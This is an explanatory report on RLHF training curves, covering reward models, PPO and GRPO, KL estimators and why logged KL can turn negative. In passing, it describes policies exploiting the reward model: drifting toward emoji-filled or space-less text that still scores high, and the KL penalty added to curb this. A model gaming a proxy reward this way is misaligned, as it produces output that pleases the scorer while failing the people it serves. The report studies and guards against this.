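# Training curves in RLHF: what KL, reward and length curves show about convergence and stability

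## How RLHF training works and what its curves record

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text, but the most likely continuation is often not the most useful answer. RLHF uses three stages to make the answers more useful. First, people write good answers for the model to imitate. Next, other people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from the comparisons to score any answer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. During this last stage, which can run for hours or days, the software logs the reward, the divergence from the starting model, the length of the answers and a few other numbers at every step. The training curves plot these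 numbers over time.

### The three stages

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) built an open reproduction of a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which a model learns to summarise Reddit posts. The experiment is small enough to follow from end to end. They took pre-trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is ordinary next-token prediction, on 116,722 posts with human-written summaries.

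For the second stage they had 92,858 pairs of summaries, with a record of which one a human rater preferred. The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where y_c is the response the rater chose and y_r the one the rater rejected. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so σ of the score difference is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. Only the difference enters. Add five points to every score and the loss stays as it was, which means that a reward curve has no natural zero; Huang and colleagues set one by shifting the scores until the human-written summaries averaged 0. Their reward models were also far from perfect judges. On validation comparisons, many of them between kinds of summary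 that the training data did not cover, the models agreed with the raters about 63% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 69% at 6.9 billion.

In the third stage the language model goes by the name of policy, written π. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, and a second copy, frozen, stays alongside as the reference model, π_ref. Training then tries to maximise the penalised reward, averaged over prompts and over the responses the policy writes:

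$$\text{penalised reward} = r(x,y) - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The score r(x, y) is the proxy reward, because it stands in for the human judgement that nobody can collect a million times over. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. To get it, take responses that the policy itself writes, ask how much more probable each one is under the policy than under the reference model, and average the answers on a logarithmic scale:

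$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

KL is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Suppose only two responses were possible, the reference model gave each a probability of 0.5, and training moved the policy to 0.8 and 0.2. The KL would be 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19 nats. The exact KL is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, but training logs record an estimate from sampled tokens. Each token contributes to this estimate because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Huang and colleagues plot the sum over the response. A log that reports the mean per token will have far smaller values for the same policy.

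The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues used 0.05, at which 20 nats of KL reduce the reward by one point. Without the penalty, the policy can drift toward poorly written text that still gets a high reward. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, a help page for its widely used open-source library TRL, gives the example of responses full of exclamation marks or emojis. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) write in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that the penalty keeps the policy from narrowing too early to one way of answering and keeps responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

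### PPO and GRPO

The classic algorithm for the third stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Besides the policy, the reference model and the reward model, it needs a value model, which predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is the reward it led to minus the reward the value model had predicted. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. It also removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, on any one batch of responses.

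Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common variant, drops the value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and takes its baseline from their scores, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. It also usually puts the KL penalty in the loss, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward.

### One training step

Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from his course on RLHF, sets out the order of operations in a PPO step, which determines what each logged number measures.

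The policy first writes a response to each prompt in the batch, and the length curve records the average length of these responses. In the summarisation runs, each batch held 512 responses of at most 53 tokens, so a full run of a million responses took about 1,950 batches. Each batch added one noisy average to every curve.

The reward model then scores each response, and the mean of the scores is the proxy reward. The reward model learned to give a meaningful score only at the end-of-text token, so implementations commonly lower the score of any response that lacks one. Part of an early rise in the proxy reward can therefore come from the policy learning to end its responses before the length limit.

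Next, the policy and the reference model each compute a log-probability for every token in the responses. The per-token differences give the KL to the reference. At the first step the two models are identical, so the KL should be zero. Huang and colleagues switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a different log-probability each time, which makes the KL unreliable.

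Each token then receives a reward of −β times its KL contribution, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Huang and colleagues print one summary in which the final token has a score of 4.50 and all the other entries are KL penalties. The penalised reward is the sum of these token rewards over each response, averaged over the batch.

Only now does the policy change. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages and makes several passes over the same batch (four in the summarisation runs), recomputing the policy's log-probabilities on each pass and comparing them with the ones it stored at sampling. This comparison yields the KL to the previous policy and the clip fraction, which is the share of tokens that have hit PPO's limit. The loss arises here too. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation of TRL's PPO program, lists the names under which most of these numbers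 appear:

| Logged number | When it arises | Name in TRL's PPO log |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Reward model scores the responses | `objective/scores` |
| KL to the reference | Policy and reference model compute log-probabilities, before the update | `objective/kl` |
| Penalised reward | Subtraction of the KL penalty | `objective/rlhf_reward` |
| KL to the previous policy | During the update | `policy/approxkl_avg` |
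| Clip fraction | During the update | `policy/clipfrac_avg` |
| Policy loss | During the update | `loss/policy_avg` |

The reward and the KL to the reference logged at each step describe the policy before that step's update. If an update damages the policy, the KL to the previous policy jumps at that step, and the reward curve changes one step later.

### Three reward curves, two KL curves

A chart titled "reward" may show the proxy reward, the penalised reward or the reward on held-out prompts. The proxy reward is the reward model's score alone. The penalised reward, which PPO maximises, subtracts β times the KL from that score, so it can fall while the proxy reward rises. If the score climbs from 2 to 3 while the KL goes from 10 to 40 nats, the penalised reward at β = 0.05 falls from 1.5 to 1.0. The held-out reward is the score for the policy's responses to prompts set aside from training.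 It helps show whether the policy does less well on new prompts than on its training prompts, which could in principle happen because training goes over the same prompts many times (more than eight in the summarisation runs). The same reward model does the scoring, so the held-out reward still includes its mistakes. A GRPO log normally shows the reward before any penalty and a PPO log may show it after, so their reward curves may not be directly comparable.

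KL to the reference measures how far the policy has moved since training began, while KL to the previous policy measures how far it moved in one update. A run can take two thousand small steps in the same direction and finish very far from its starting point without anything unusual appearing in the curve for KL to the previous policy. PPO's clipping acts on each update and does not limit the total change, which is why there is also a penalty on KL to the reference. This report uses β only for the coefficient on KL to the reference. Zheng and colleagues write η for that coefficient and use β, in a variant of PPO, for a penalty on KL to the previous policy.

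Some runs have no KL curve. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, TRL's GRPO trainer sets the KL penalty coefficient β to zero by default and logs the KL only when β is nonzero. The default follows studies of reasoning training, where a program checks the answer and there is no learned reward model to exploit. Anyone who uses the trainer with a reward model has to set β to a nonzero value to get the curve.

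### Why the loss curve says little

In supervised learning, the loss is the curve to watch because it averages the model's error over a fixed body of data, so a lower value means better predictions on that data. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its teaching material on reinforcement learning, says that in this setting "the loss function means nothing" and gives two reasons. First, the data depend on the policy. Each batch consists of responses that the current policy has just written, so the losses at step 100 and step 1,000 are computed on different texts. Second, the loss is a surrogate, a formula whose slope at the current parameters points toward higher reward but whose value does not measure performance.

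On PPO's first pass over a batch, the policy has not yet changed, so the ratio of new to old probabilities is exactly 1 for each token and the policy loss reduces to minus the average advantage. Most implementations rescale advantages to average zero, so the loss starts near zero on every batch, whether the policy is good or broken. In GRPO, advantages within a group sum to zero by construction, so with one update per batch and each response weighted equally, the loss equals β times the KL. A user in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* posted a log with a loss of 0.0 and a gradient norm of 0.098, which means that the parameters were moving. The rewards in that run apparently came from scoring functions for format and hints, not from a reward model. A reply multiplied the final KL, 0.00055, by a β of 0.04 and got 0.000022, almost exactly the training loss reported at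 the end of the run.

Lambert's monitoring table nevertheless lists a decreasing policy loss as healthy. The derivation supports OpenAI's view, though a policy loss that diverges or becomes NaN should certainly trigger an alarm. The value model's loss, by contrast, measures prediction error. If it never falls, the value model is not learning and the advantages are mostly noise.

### Three questions to put to a curve

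People bring three questions to these charts and tend to run them together: has training settled, is it stable, and is the model better?

Training has converged when the policy is near an optimum of the penalised reward. Flat curves for the penalised reward and for KL to the reference are evidence of convergence if the updates are still large enough to move them. Huang and colleagues used a linear learning-rate schedule, which in its usual form shrinks the updates toward zero by the end of the run. Under such a schedule, every curve flattens whether or not the policy is near an optimum. Lambert adds that plateaus in PPO often come from noisy estimates and end once the batches are larger.

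Stability concerns how much the policy changes from one step to the next. The KL to the previous policy, the clip fraction and the probability ratio measure this directly. Hugging Face advises that the mean ratio should stay around 1.0, and treats values such as 2.0 or 0.1 as a sign that single updates are too drastic. Repeating a run with other random seeds tests whether the same settings lead to similar results, which the log of a single run cannot show.

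Judging whether the model has improved requires evaluating its responses. Hugging Face tested its PPO program by having another language model, GPT-4o mini, judge the summaries. The judge preferred the trained policy's summaries 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the SFT model's. According to the program's documentation, the penalised reward is the ultimate objective and should keep rising if training works as intended. It did rise in two of the 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues. Those runs reached KL values of around 50 and 85 nats, which meant penalties of 2.5 and 4.25 points at β = 0.05, but the proxy reward rose by more than that. Yet GPT-3.5, the judge in that study, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the policy was writing whole sentences with no spaces between the words.

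## How the KL curve is estimated from samples

The KL to the reference is an average over every response the policy could write, and there are too many to go through. Current models have vocabularies of 130,000 to 260,000 tokens (Zhang and Ba, 2026, *EMA Policy Gradient*). The smaller vocabulary allows about 10^271 responses of 53 tokens, the length limit in the summarisation runs of Huang and colleagues. A formula gives the KL directly for some simple distributions, such as two Gaussians (bell curves), but Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, see no reason to expect one for neural language models. Training software therefore estimates the KL from the responses in the current batch.

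The estimate can proceed token by token. As Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write it, the KL over whole responses is the expected sum of the KLs between next-token distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

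Here y_{<t} is the part of the response before token t. The KL at a single position is a sum over the vocabulary, so it can be computed exactly. Doing this at every position requires both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, or about seven billion numbers for a batch of 512 responses of 53 tokens each. The more common method uses less memory because it keeps only two numbers per position, the probabilities that the policy and the reference model gave to the token the policy wrote.

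### k1, k2 and k3

Three formulas for turning those two probabilities into a KL estimate come from a blog post by John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper. For a token sampled from the policy, let

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})}{\pi(\text{token})}$$

In this notation, the estimators that Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares are

$$k_1=-\log(\text{ratio}),\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\,(\log \text{ratio})^2,\qquad k_3=\text{ratio}-1-\log(\text{ratio})$$

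k1 is the difference in log-probability that the definition of KL averages, so it has no bias. It is negative for any token that the reference model finds more probable than the policy does, and a batch with many such tokens can have a negative average even though the true KL cannot be negative.

k1 is also noisy when the two models are close. Suppose the ratio is 1 + ε, with ε small. Then k1 is roughly −ε + ε²/2. The −ε averages to zero, because the ratio averages exactly 1 over tokens drawn from the policy, and the KL comes from the much smaller ε²/2. On any one token, though, −ε dominates.

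k2 is never negative, since it is a square, and for small ε it is about ε²/2 with no first-order term. That removes most of the noise. The cost is a bias, which is tiny when the models are close and grows as they separate.

k3 starts from k1 and adds ratio − 1, a quantity with an average of zero that tends to be high when k1 is low. The two fluctuations partly cancel and the average stays correct. Statisticians call such an addition a control variate. k3 cannot be negative either, because log(x) never exceeds x − 1.

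Schulman tested the formulas on ten million samples from two pairs of Gaussians with the same width. The means were 0.1 standard deviations apart in one pair and one standard deviation apart in the other.

| Estimator | Can one sample be negative? | Bias at KL 0.005 | Bias at KL 0.5 | Standard deviation ÷ true KL, at KL 0.005 | Standard deviation ÷ true KL, at KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
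| k2 | no | 0.2% | 25% | 1.42 | 1.73 |
| k3 | no | 0 | 0 | 1.42 | 1.7 |

A batch of 512 responses of 53 tokens has about 27,000 tokens. If the tokens were independent and behaved like the closer pair of Gaussians, the typical error of the batch average would be 12% of the true KL with k1 and 0.9% with k3. Tokens in a response are not independent, so these figures are only a guide, but they explain why a k1 curve can be noisy early in training, when the KL is still close to zero.

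### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference model gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The true KL is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.223 nats.

| | Policy writes A | Policy writes B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| k1 | −0.470 | +0.916 | 0.223 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.265 |
| k3 | 0.130 | 0.316 | 0.223 |

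k1 and k3 both average to the true value, and k2 comes out 19% too high. The two possible k1 values lie on either side of zero, whereas those of k3 are both positive and fairly close together. In a batch of only four tokens, k1 would average below zero whenever A came up three or four times, which happens in 5 cases out of 16. Over thousands of tokens, chance alone becomes an implausible explanation for a clearly negative average, and altered sampling is one of the causes to look for.

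k3 is not a strictly better estimator than k1 and k2 when the policy almost never produces an output that is likely under the reference model, although Schulman wrote that it appears to be, based on his Gaussian test. If the policy moves to 0.01 for A and 0.99 for B, with the reference model unchanged, the true KL is 1.54 nats. k3 is 0.80 when the sample is B, but in the 1% of samples that are A, the ratio is 80 and k3 is 74.6. The standard deviation of k3 is now 7.3, compared with 0.6 for k1. A small batch with no A samples gives a k3 average of 0.80, about half the true KL. The bias of k2 also changes direction, and its average of 1.36 is 12% too low.

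### Estimators with less noise

Amini and colleagues found this weakness of k3 in a real language model. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and estimated its KL to the version before that training, using 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, about 16 times as large. The worst cases were negative reviews, to which the original model assigned fairly high probability and which the trained model hardly ever wrote. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability in computing the ratio, though the average would also be low if the sample missed rare, very large values. They applied k3 to the probability of each whole response. RLHF programs usually apply it to single tokens, where the ratios are far less extreme, so their k3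 curves are not necessarily this unreliable.

The Rao–Blackwellised estimator uses the exact next-token KL. The policy still samples the responses, but at each position the program sums over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. This removes the noise from the choice of that token and leaves only the noise from the text before it. The estimator's variance is guaranteed to be no higher than that of k1, and its estimate can never be negative. On the film reviews, it gave a KL of 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11. Its variance was roughly half that of k1, so it would need about half as many responses for the same precision.

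They also used the new estimator in training, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Across five runs per method, reward and KL varied much less between runs with this estimator than with k1's sampled gradient. The new estimator also produced 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL. The models were small and the reward was simple, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison at a larger scale.

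The extra arithmetic is minor, since a language model computes the full next-token distribution anyway. Memory is more of an obstacle, particularly when the KL is part of the loss and the program must store the distributions for differentiation. Zhang and Ba propose a compromise called Top-k KL. It computes the sum exactly for the k most probable tokens, 32 in their main experiments, and draws one extra token to estimate the contribution of the rest. The estimate is unbiased for any k.

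### A correct value can come with a wrong gradient

A KL curve records the KL's value, but training also requires its gradient to determine the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. An estimator that gives the right value on average can still give the wrong gradient.

Let k(y) be any estimator computed on a response y. Its expected value is the sum of π(y)k(y) over all responses. The policy's parameters affect this sum in two ways: they determine how often each response comes up, and they appear inside k itself. Since ∇π = π∇log π, the product rule gives

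$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla k\big]$$

Putting k in the loss and differentiating it gives only E[∇k], because automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed data. Subtracting k from the reward gives only E[k∇log π], because the policy gradient treats the reward as a constant. Whether either term alone gives the correct KL gradient depends on the estimator.

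**k1 in the loss.** The reference model is frozen, so ∇k1 = ∇log π. Its average is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

because probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. On average the penalty does nothing except add noise, while the KL curve still shows correct values. It also follows that E[k1∇log π] is the entire gradient of the KL, so k1 works properly in the reward, as in PPO.

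When k2 is used in the loss, its gradient is k1∇log π, because k2 is half the square of k1. On average, this equals the gradient that k1 gives in the reward. k2 therefore has the correct gradient, even though its value is a biased estimate of the KL.

**k3 in the loss.** Differentiating gives (1 − ratio)∇log π. The part with the 1 averages to zero, as it did for k1. In the other part, multiplying by the ratio turns an average over the policy's tokens into one over the reference model's:

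$$-\sum_y\pi(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

This is the gradient of the KL with the two models swapped. Most papers call KL(π‖π_ref), the quantity in the penalised reward, the reverse KL, and KL(π_ref‖π) the forward KL. Tang and Munos call KL(π_ref‖π) the reverse KL, so their paper is easy to misread alongside the others.

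In the two-token example, suppose the policy gives each token a probability of 0.5. The correct gradient of the KL with respect to the logit of A is then −0.347. The logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability, and the minus sign means that making A more probable lowers the KL.

| Estimator | Average value (true KL 0.223) | Average gradient in the loss | Average gradient in the reward |
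|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.223 | 0 | −0.347 |
| k2 | 0.265 | −0.347 | −0.077 |
| k3 | 0.223 | −0.300 | −0.047 |

k3 in the loss is close to correct here because the two distributions are fairly similar. k3 in the reward has only about an eighth of the correct strength, and with the policy at 0.01 and 0.99 its gradient changes sign, to +0.73. The estimate of 74.6 for A then acts as a large penalty on the very token that the policy should write more often, so the "penalty" pushes the policy further from the reference model. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, derive the bias of k3 in each position and point out that using it in both restores the missing term. The bottom row of the table confirms this: −0.300 and −0.047 add up to −0.347.

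Replacing the reverse KL with the forward KL also changes the policy that training converges to. Suppose the reference model gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, A earns one point more reward than B, and β is 0.1. Under the reverse KL, the optimal policy writes B about once in 22,000 tokens. Under the forward KL, it writes B almost 5% of the time, because the forward KL heavily penalizes a policy for rarely writing tokens that the reference model often writes. Tang and Munos confirmed the difference in a simulation with 100 possible responses, where training with k3 in the loss converged to the forward-KL optimum. They call this a bug, since k3's useful gradient comes entirely from the control variate. Multiplying that added term by any number λ leaves the average KL value unchanged but makes the gradient λ times as strong.

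Zhang and Ba correct k3 by multiplying it by π/π̄, where π̄ is π treated as a constant when differentiating. The factor equals 1, so the value does not change, but differentiating the factor adds the term k3∇log π, which is missing from the gradient of k3 alone. Multiplying k1 by the same factor, with k1 held constant, also gives the correct value and gradient for each token.

In a whole response, each token affects the text after it, so it also affects the KL at later positions. The full KL gradient therefore weights each token's ∇log π by the sum of the k1 values from that token to the end of the response. Differentiating k2 token by token weights it by only that token's own k1. Using k3 in the loss also ignores the effect on later positions, so it gives a forward-KL gradient at each position separately, on text sampled from the policy.

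Tang and Munos consider the token-by-token version at best a partial gradient. Zhang and Ba agree with the mathematics but prefer that version for reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards, where responses are long and the full version penalises every token for all the divergence that follows it. The full gradient is correct for the penalised reward as RLHF defines it, but it may be too noisy to work best on very long responses.

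### Sum or mean over tokens

If responses grow from 100 to 230 tokens during a run while the divergence stays at 0.05 nats per token, a curve of the KL summed over each response rises from 5 to 11.5 nats, and a curve of the mean per token stays flat. Both curves are correct, but only the sum is the KL in the penalised reward.

A KL value means little without the response length. The summarisation runs that reached about 50 and 85 nats had responses of at most 53 tokens, so their KL averaged at least 0.9 and 1.6 nats per token, respectively. Over 1,000 tokens, 50 nats would average 0.05 nats per token.

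A value logged as "KL" could also be any of three averages. Suppose a batch has one response of 10 tokens with a total KL of 2 nats and another of 100 tokens with 5 nats. Dividing the batch's total KL by its number of tokens gives 7/110, or 0.064 nats per token. Averaging within each response first gives 0.2 and 0.05, with a mean of 0.125 nats per token. Averaging the two totals gives 3.5 nats per response.

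With k2 and k3, it also matters whether the program applies the formula to each token and then adds the results, or adds the tokens' log ratios first and then applies the formula. The order makes no difference for k1, because the log ratios just add. If the true KL of a response is 20 nats, k2 applied to whole responses must average at least ½ × 20², or 200, but its gradient is still correct, including the effect of each token on later ones.

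k3 on whole responses can be worse still: a single response that the reference model finds more probable than the policy does by 20 nats produces a value of about 485 million. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, had to deal with this in experiments with verifiable rewards. Diffusion language models refine a whole text in several passes and do not readily provide token-by-token probabilities, so Ou and colleagues worked with an approximate log-probability for each response. They chose k2 because it has no exponential.

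### When two KL curves are comparable

Two KL curves can be compared if they use the same estimator, the same sum or mean, and the same sampling settings. Readers cannot infer any of these from the name of the training library. Shah and colleagues list the options that select k1 as a reward penalty in three common libraries, VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. Those options control the penalty, but the code that logs the KL may use a different formula. The algorithm is at most a hint, since early RLHF work with PPO used k1 in the reward, whereas GRPO popularised k3 in the loss.

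According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the function in TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, returns one k3 value per token, and the program that calls it then takes the sum or mean. The documentation warns that the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens were sampled from the distribution whose log-probabilities the program supplies.

Sampling settings can violate that condition. Many programs let the user change the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more or less random, or exclude improbable tokens. If the program then computes log-probabilities without those changes, they describe a different distribution from the one that produced the samples. Using responses from an older version of the policy creates a similar mismatch. Zhang and Ba correct for it by weighting each token by its probability under the current policy divided by its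 probability under the distribution that produced it.

Finished models can be compared even if their training logs are incompatible. One can sample new responses from each model on the same prompts, leaving its token probabilities unaltered, and compute the summed k1 against the same reference model. Reporting the average response length as well lets readers convert the sum into nats per token.

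## Why a negative KL value is a warning sign

The exact KL cannot be negative, because it is the average of k3, which is never negative. *Re-understanding KL Approximation from an RL-for-LLM Lens* (2025), a commentary on Schulman's post, states that roughly half of single log ratios (k1) are negative, so a small batch can average below zero by chance. When the average falls far below zero or stays negative, it is usually because the tokens did not come from the distribution whose log-probabilities the program computed.

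### How far below zero chance can go

Suppose a log records k1 summed over each response and averaged over N responses. While the policy is close to the reference model, the variance of the summed log ratio is about twice the KL. This follows from the expansion of k1 for small ε: the noise comes from the −ε term, whose variance is the average of ε², and the KL is half of that. The standard error of the batch mean is then

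$$\text{standard error}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}}{N}}$$

With 64 responses and a true KL of 0.02 nats, the standard error of the KL estimate is 0.025, which is larger than the KL itself. About one batch in five would average below zero. At a true KL of 5 nats, the standard error is 0.40, so zero is more than twelve standard errors away.

The approximation assumes that either the drift is small or the log ratio is normally distributed. If the log ratio is normal, its variance is exactly twice the KL, however large the KL is, which is why the formula reproduces the k1 figures from Schulman's Gaussian test. A language model's log ratio may not be normal, but the formula agrees with one real measurement. Using 512 responses on film reviews, Amini and colleagues measured a KL of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16 between repetitions, the same standard deviation that the formula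 gives.

A second test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For a whole response, e to the power −k1 is the ratio π_ref(y)/π(y), which averages 1 over responses that the policy writes. The product of N such ratios from independent responses also averages 1. A batch mean of −x makes this product equal to e^{Nx}, and a positive quantity with an average of 1 can reach e^{Nx} in at most a fraction e^{−Nx} of cases. So

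$$P(\text{batch mean}\le -x)\le e^{-Nx}$$

| Responses in the batch | Standard error at KL 0.02 | Standard error at KL 5 | Value that chance reaches in fewer than 1 in 1,000 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.79 | −0.44 |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| 512 | 0.009 | 0.14 | −0.014 |

All values are in nats per response, so a logged per-token mean needs to be multiplied by the response length before it is compared with the table. For example, −0.001 per token over 400 tokens is −0.4 nats per response, which is far too low to be chance in a batch of 64. Repeated negative averages are also a warning sign, because at a true KL of 0.02, five batches of 64 in a row would all average below zero only about once in 2,300 attempts.

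### When the tokens come from another distribution

Call the distribution that actually produced the tokens the sampler, written q. Adding and subtracting log q inside the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

If the sampler is the policy, the last term is zero and the logged value is the true KL. Otherwise the logged value is too low or too high. It is negative whenever the sampler is closer to the reference model than to the policy. The identity holds for a single position and for whole responses.

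In the two-token example, the policy gives each token a probability of 0.5, while the reference model gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. If a faulty sampler always picks A, its KL is 0.223 nats from the reference model (−ln 0.8) and 0.693 nats from the policy (−ln 0.5). The logged value is the first minus the second, or −0.470. The true KL of the policy from the reference model is positive (by coincidence, also 0.223). A larger batch does not help, because every sample has the same value.

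The sampler can be faulty even when the KL value is positive. If the true KL is 8 nats and a fault subtracts 5, the curve shows 3 nats, which looks plausible.

### Truncated sampling and temperature

Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both keep odd tokens out of finished text, and both make q differ from π. If S is the set of tokens that remain at some position, and π_S and π_ref,S are the two models' distributions rescaled to that set, the mean log ratio becomes

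$$\log\frac{\pi(S)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S)}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref},S})$$

The first term is negative if the policy gives its top-k tokens less total probability than the reference model does. Hugging Face describes a case in which the policy smooths out its distribution and the top-k tokens become less probable than under the reference model, but the program still selects them. Suppose the policy gives its top 50 tokens a total probability of 0.80, the reference model gives the same tokens 0.95, and the relative probabilities within the set and within the remaining tokens are the same in both models. With top-k sampling at k = 50, the logged KL is then −0.17 nats per token, or −9.1 over 53 tokens, while the true KL is +0.14 nats per token.

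Top-p sampling distorts the KL estimate less than top-k sampling does. The tokens it keeps have a total probability of at least p under the policy, so the mean log ratio at a position cannot fall below log p. For p = 0.95, the limit is about −0.051 nats per token, which still allows −51 nats over 1,000 tokens. Top-k sampling has no useful limit of this kind.

Sampling temperature has a similar effect. A temperature below 1 makes the policy's most likely tokens appear in the samples more often than its log-probabilities at temperature 1 imply. If the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the true KL is 0.105. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 gives a logged value of 0.065, and sampling at 0.3 gives −0.086. A temperature of 0.7 is realistic, since Huang and colleagues used it in the summarisation runs. Dividing both models' logits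 by the sampling temperature before computing the log-probabilities solves the problem, but the curve then shows the KL between the two distributions at that temperature.

Some published recipes still truncate sampling. One recipe for reasoning tasks in Hugging Face's *Paper Index* uses top-p 0.99, top-k 100 and temperature 0.99. It also sets β to zero, so an error in the KL could not affect the reward. The same sampling settings would be riskier with a reward model and a positive β.

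### A forced minimum length

Generation software can block the end-of-text token until a response reaches a minimum length. Suppose the minimum is 20 tokens. At each blocked position the reference model gives the end token a probability of 0.1, and training has raised it to 0.9 in the policy. The other tokens share 0.9 under the reference model and 0.1 under the policy. If their proportions have not changed, every token that the program can sample has a log ratio of

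$$\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}=-2.20$$

Over twenty tokens, the total is −43.9 nats, which at β = 0.05 turns the penalty into a bonus of 2.2 points. The reward models' scores in the summarisation experiment had standard deviations of 1.4 to 1.9 on validation data, so this false bonus is larger than the typical difference between two summaries. The bonus also has no upper limit, and would be 4.5 points if the end token had a probability of 0.99.

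The true KL at each of these positions is +1.76 nats, almost all of it from the end token, which the program blocks the policy from writing. With that token blocked, the policy and the reference model in this example sample the other tokens with the same probabilities. The policy therefore gets 2.2 points for responses that, up to the twentieth token, the reference model would have written just as often.

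A minimum length can make the KL negative only if the end token becomes more probable under the policy. Hugging Face lists a minimum length among the causes of negative KL but describes the opposite change, in which the policy gives the end token a very low probability and all other tokens very high ones. That would make the KL positive. If the end token fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the other tokens would have a log ratio of ln(0.99/0.90), or +0.10, and the policy would receive a small penalty. Hugging Face's practical advice is still right. For PPO training in TRL, it recommends ordinary random sampling (`do_sample` set to `True`) with `min_length` at −1, `top_k` at 0 and `top_p` at 1.0, which switches off the minimum length and both kinds of truncation. If other settings produce a negative KL, returning to these will show whether it persists.

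### Padding, altered tokens and dropout

Responses in a batch have different lengths, so the program fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. In the summarisation setup, it samples all 53 tokens and then overwrites those after the end token with padding. The policy did not choose the padding tokens, and their log ratios can have either sign. Suppose a response has 20 real tokens whose log ratios sum to 2 nats, followed by 33 padding tokens, and the policy gives each padding token a log-probability 0.1 lower than the reference model does. If the program does not exclude the padding, it logs a KL of 2 − 3.3 = −1.3 nats.

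Excluding too many tokens is also a mistake. Hugging Face suggests using the end token as padding, because most models of this type have no padding token. A program that then identifies padding by looking for that token will also exclude the real end token. In the example with end-token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this removes the +2.20 for ending a response and keeps the −2.20 for continuing. Huang and colleagues advise using a separate padding token for a different reason. If supervised fine-tuning always leaves the end token out of the loss, the model does not learn to stop.

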